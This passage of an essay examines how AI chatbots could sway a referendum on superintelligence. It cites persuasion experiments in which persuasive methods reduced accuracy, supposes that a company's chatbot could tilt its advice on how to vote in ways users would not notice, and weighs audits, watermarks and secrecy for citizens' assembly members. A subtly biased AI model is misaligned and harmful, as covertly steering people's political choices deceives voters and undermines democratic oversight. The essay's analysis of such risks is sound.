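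Experiments provide better evidence. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same year that conversations with AI substantially changed Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The effect in a campaign would probably be smaller, because participants in such studies have agreed to talk to a chatbot, while voters can close the window. But even a small effect might decide a close vote. At Zwentendorf, fewer than 15,000 people changing sides would have reversed the result.

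In a vote on superintelligence, the companies with the most at stake would also run some of the main sources of information about it. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Many of them would presumably ask ChatGPT how to vote, and a slight bias in its answers would be hard for any single user to notice.

Altman proposes independent audits of algorithms, AI platforms run in the public interest, and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. Watermarks will do little against someone who runs a freely downloadable model and removes them. Audits are more promising because a few chatbots reach most users. During a campaign, auditors could ask each chatbot the same questions every day and publish any lean towards one side. A law could also require the chatbots to link to each campaign's own arguments.

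A citizens' assembly is less vulnerable to mass persuasion than an electorate, because its members hear both sides and can question what they read online. But a lab or a foreign government could find and bribe or threaten 1,000 members, which it couldn't do to a whole electorate. The organisers should keep the members' names secret until they have voted, and afterwards protect the anonymity of any who want it.
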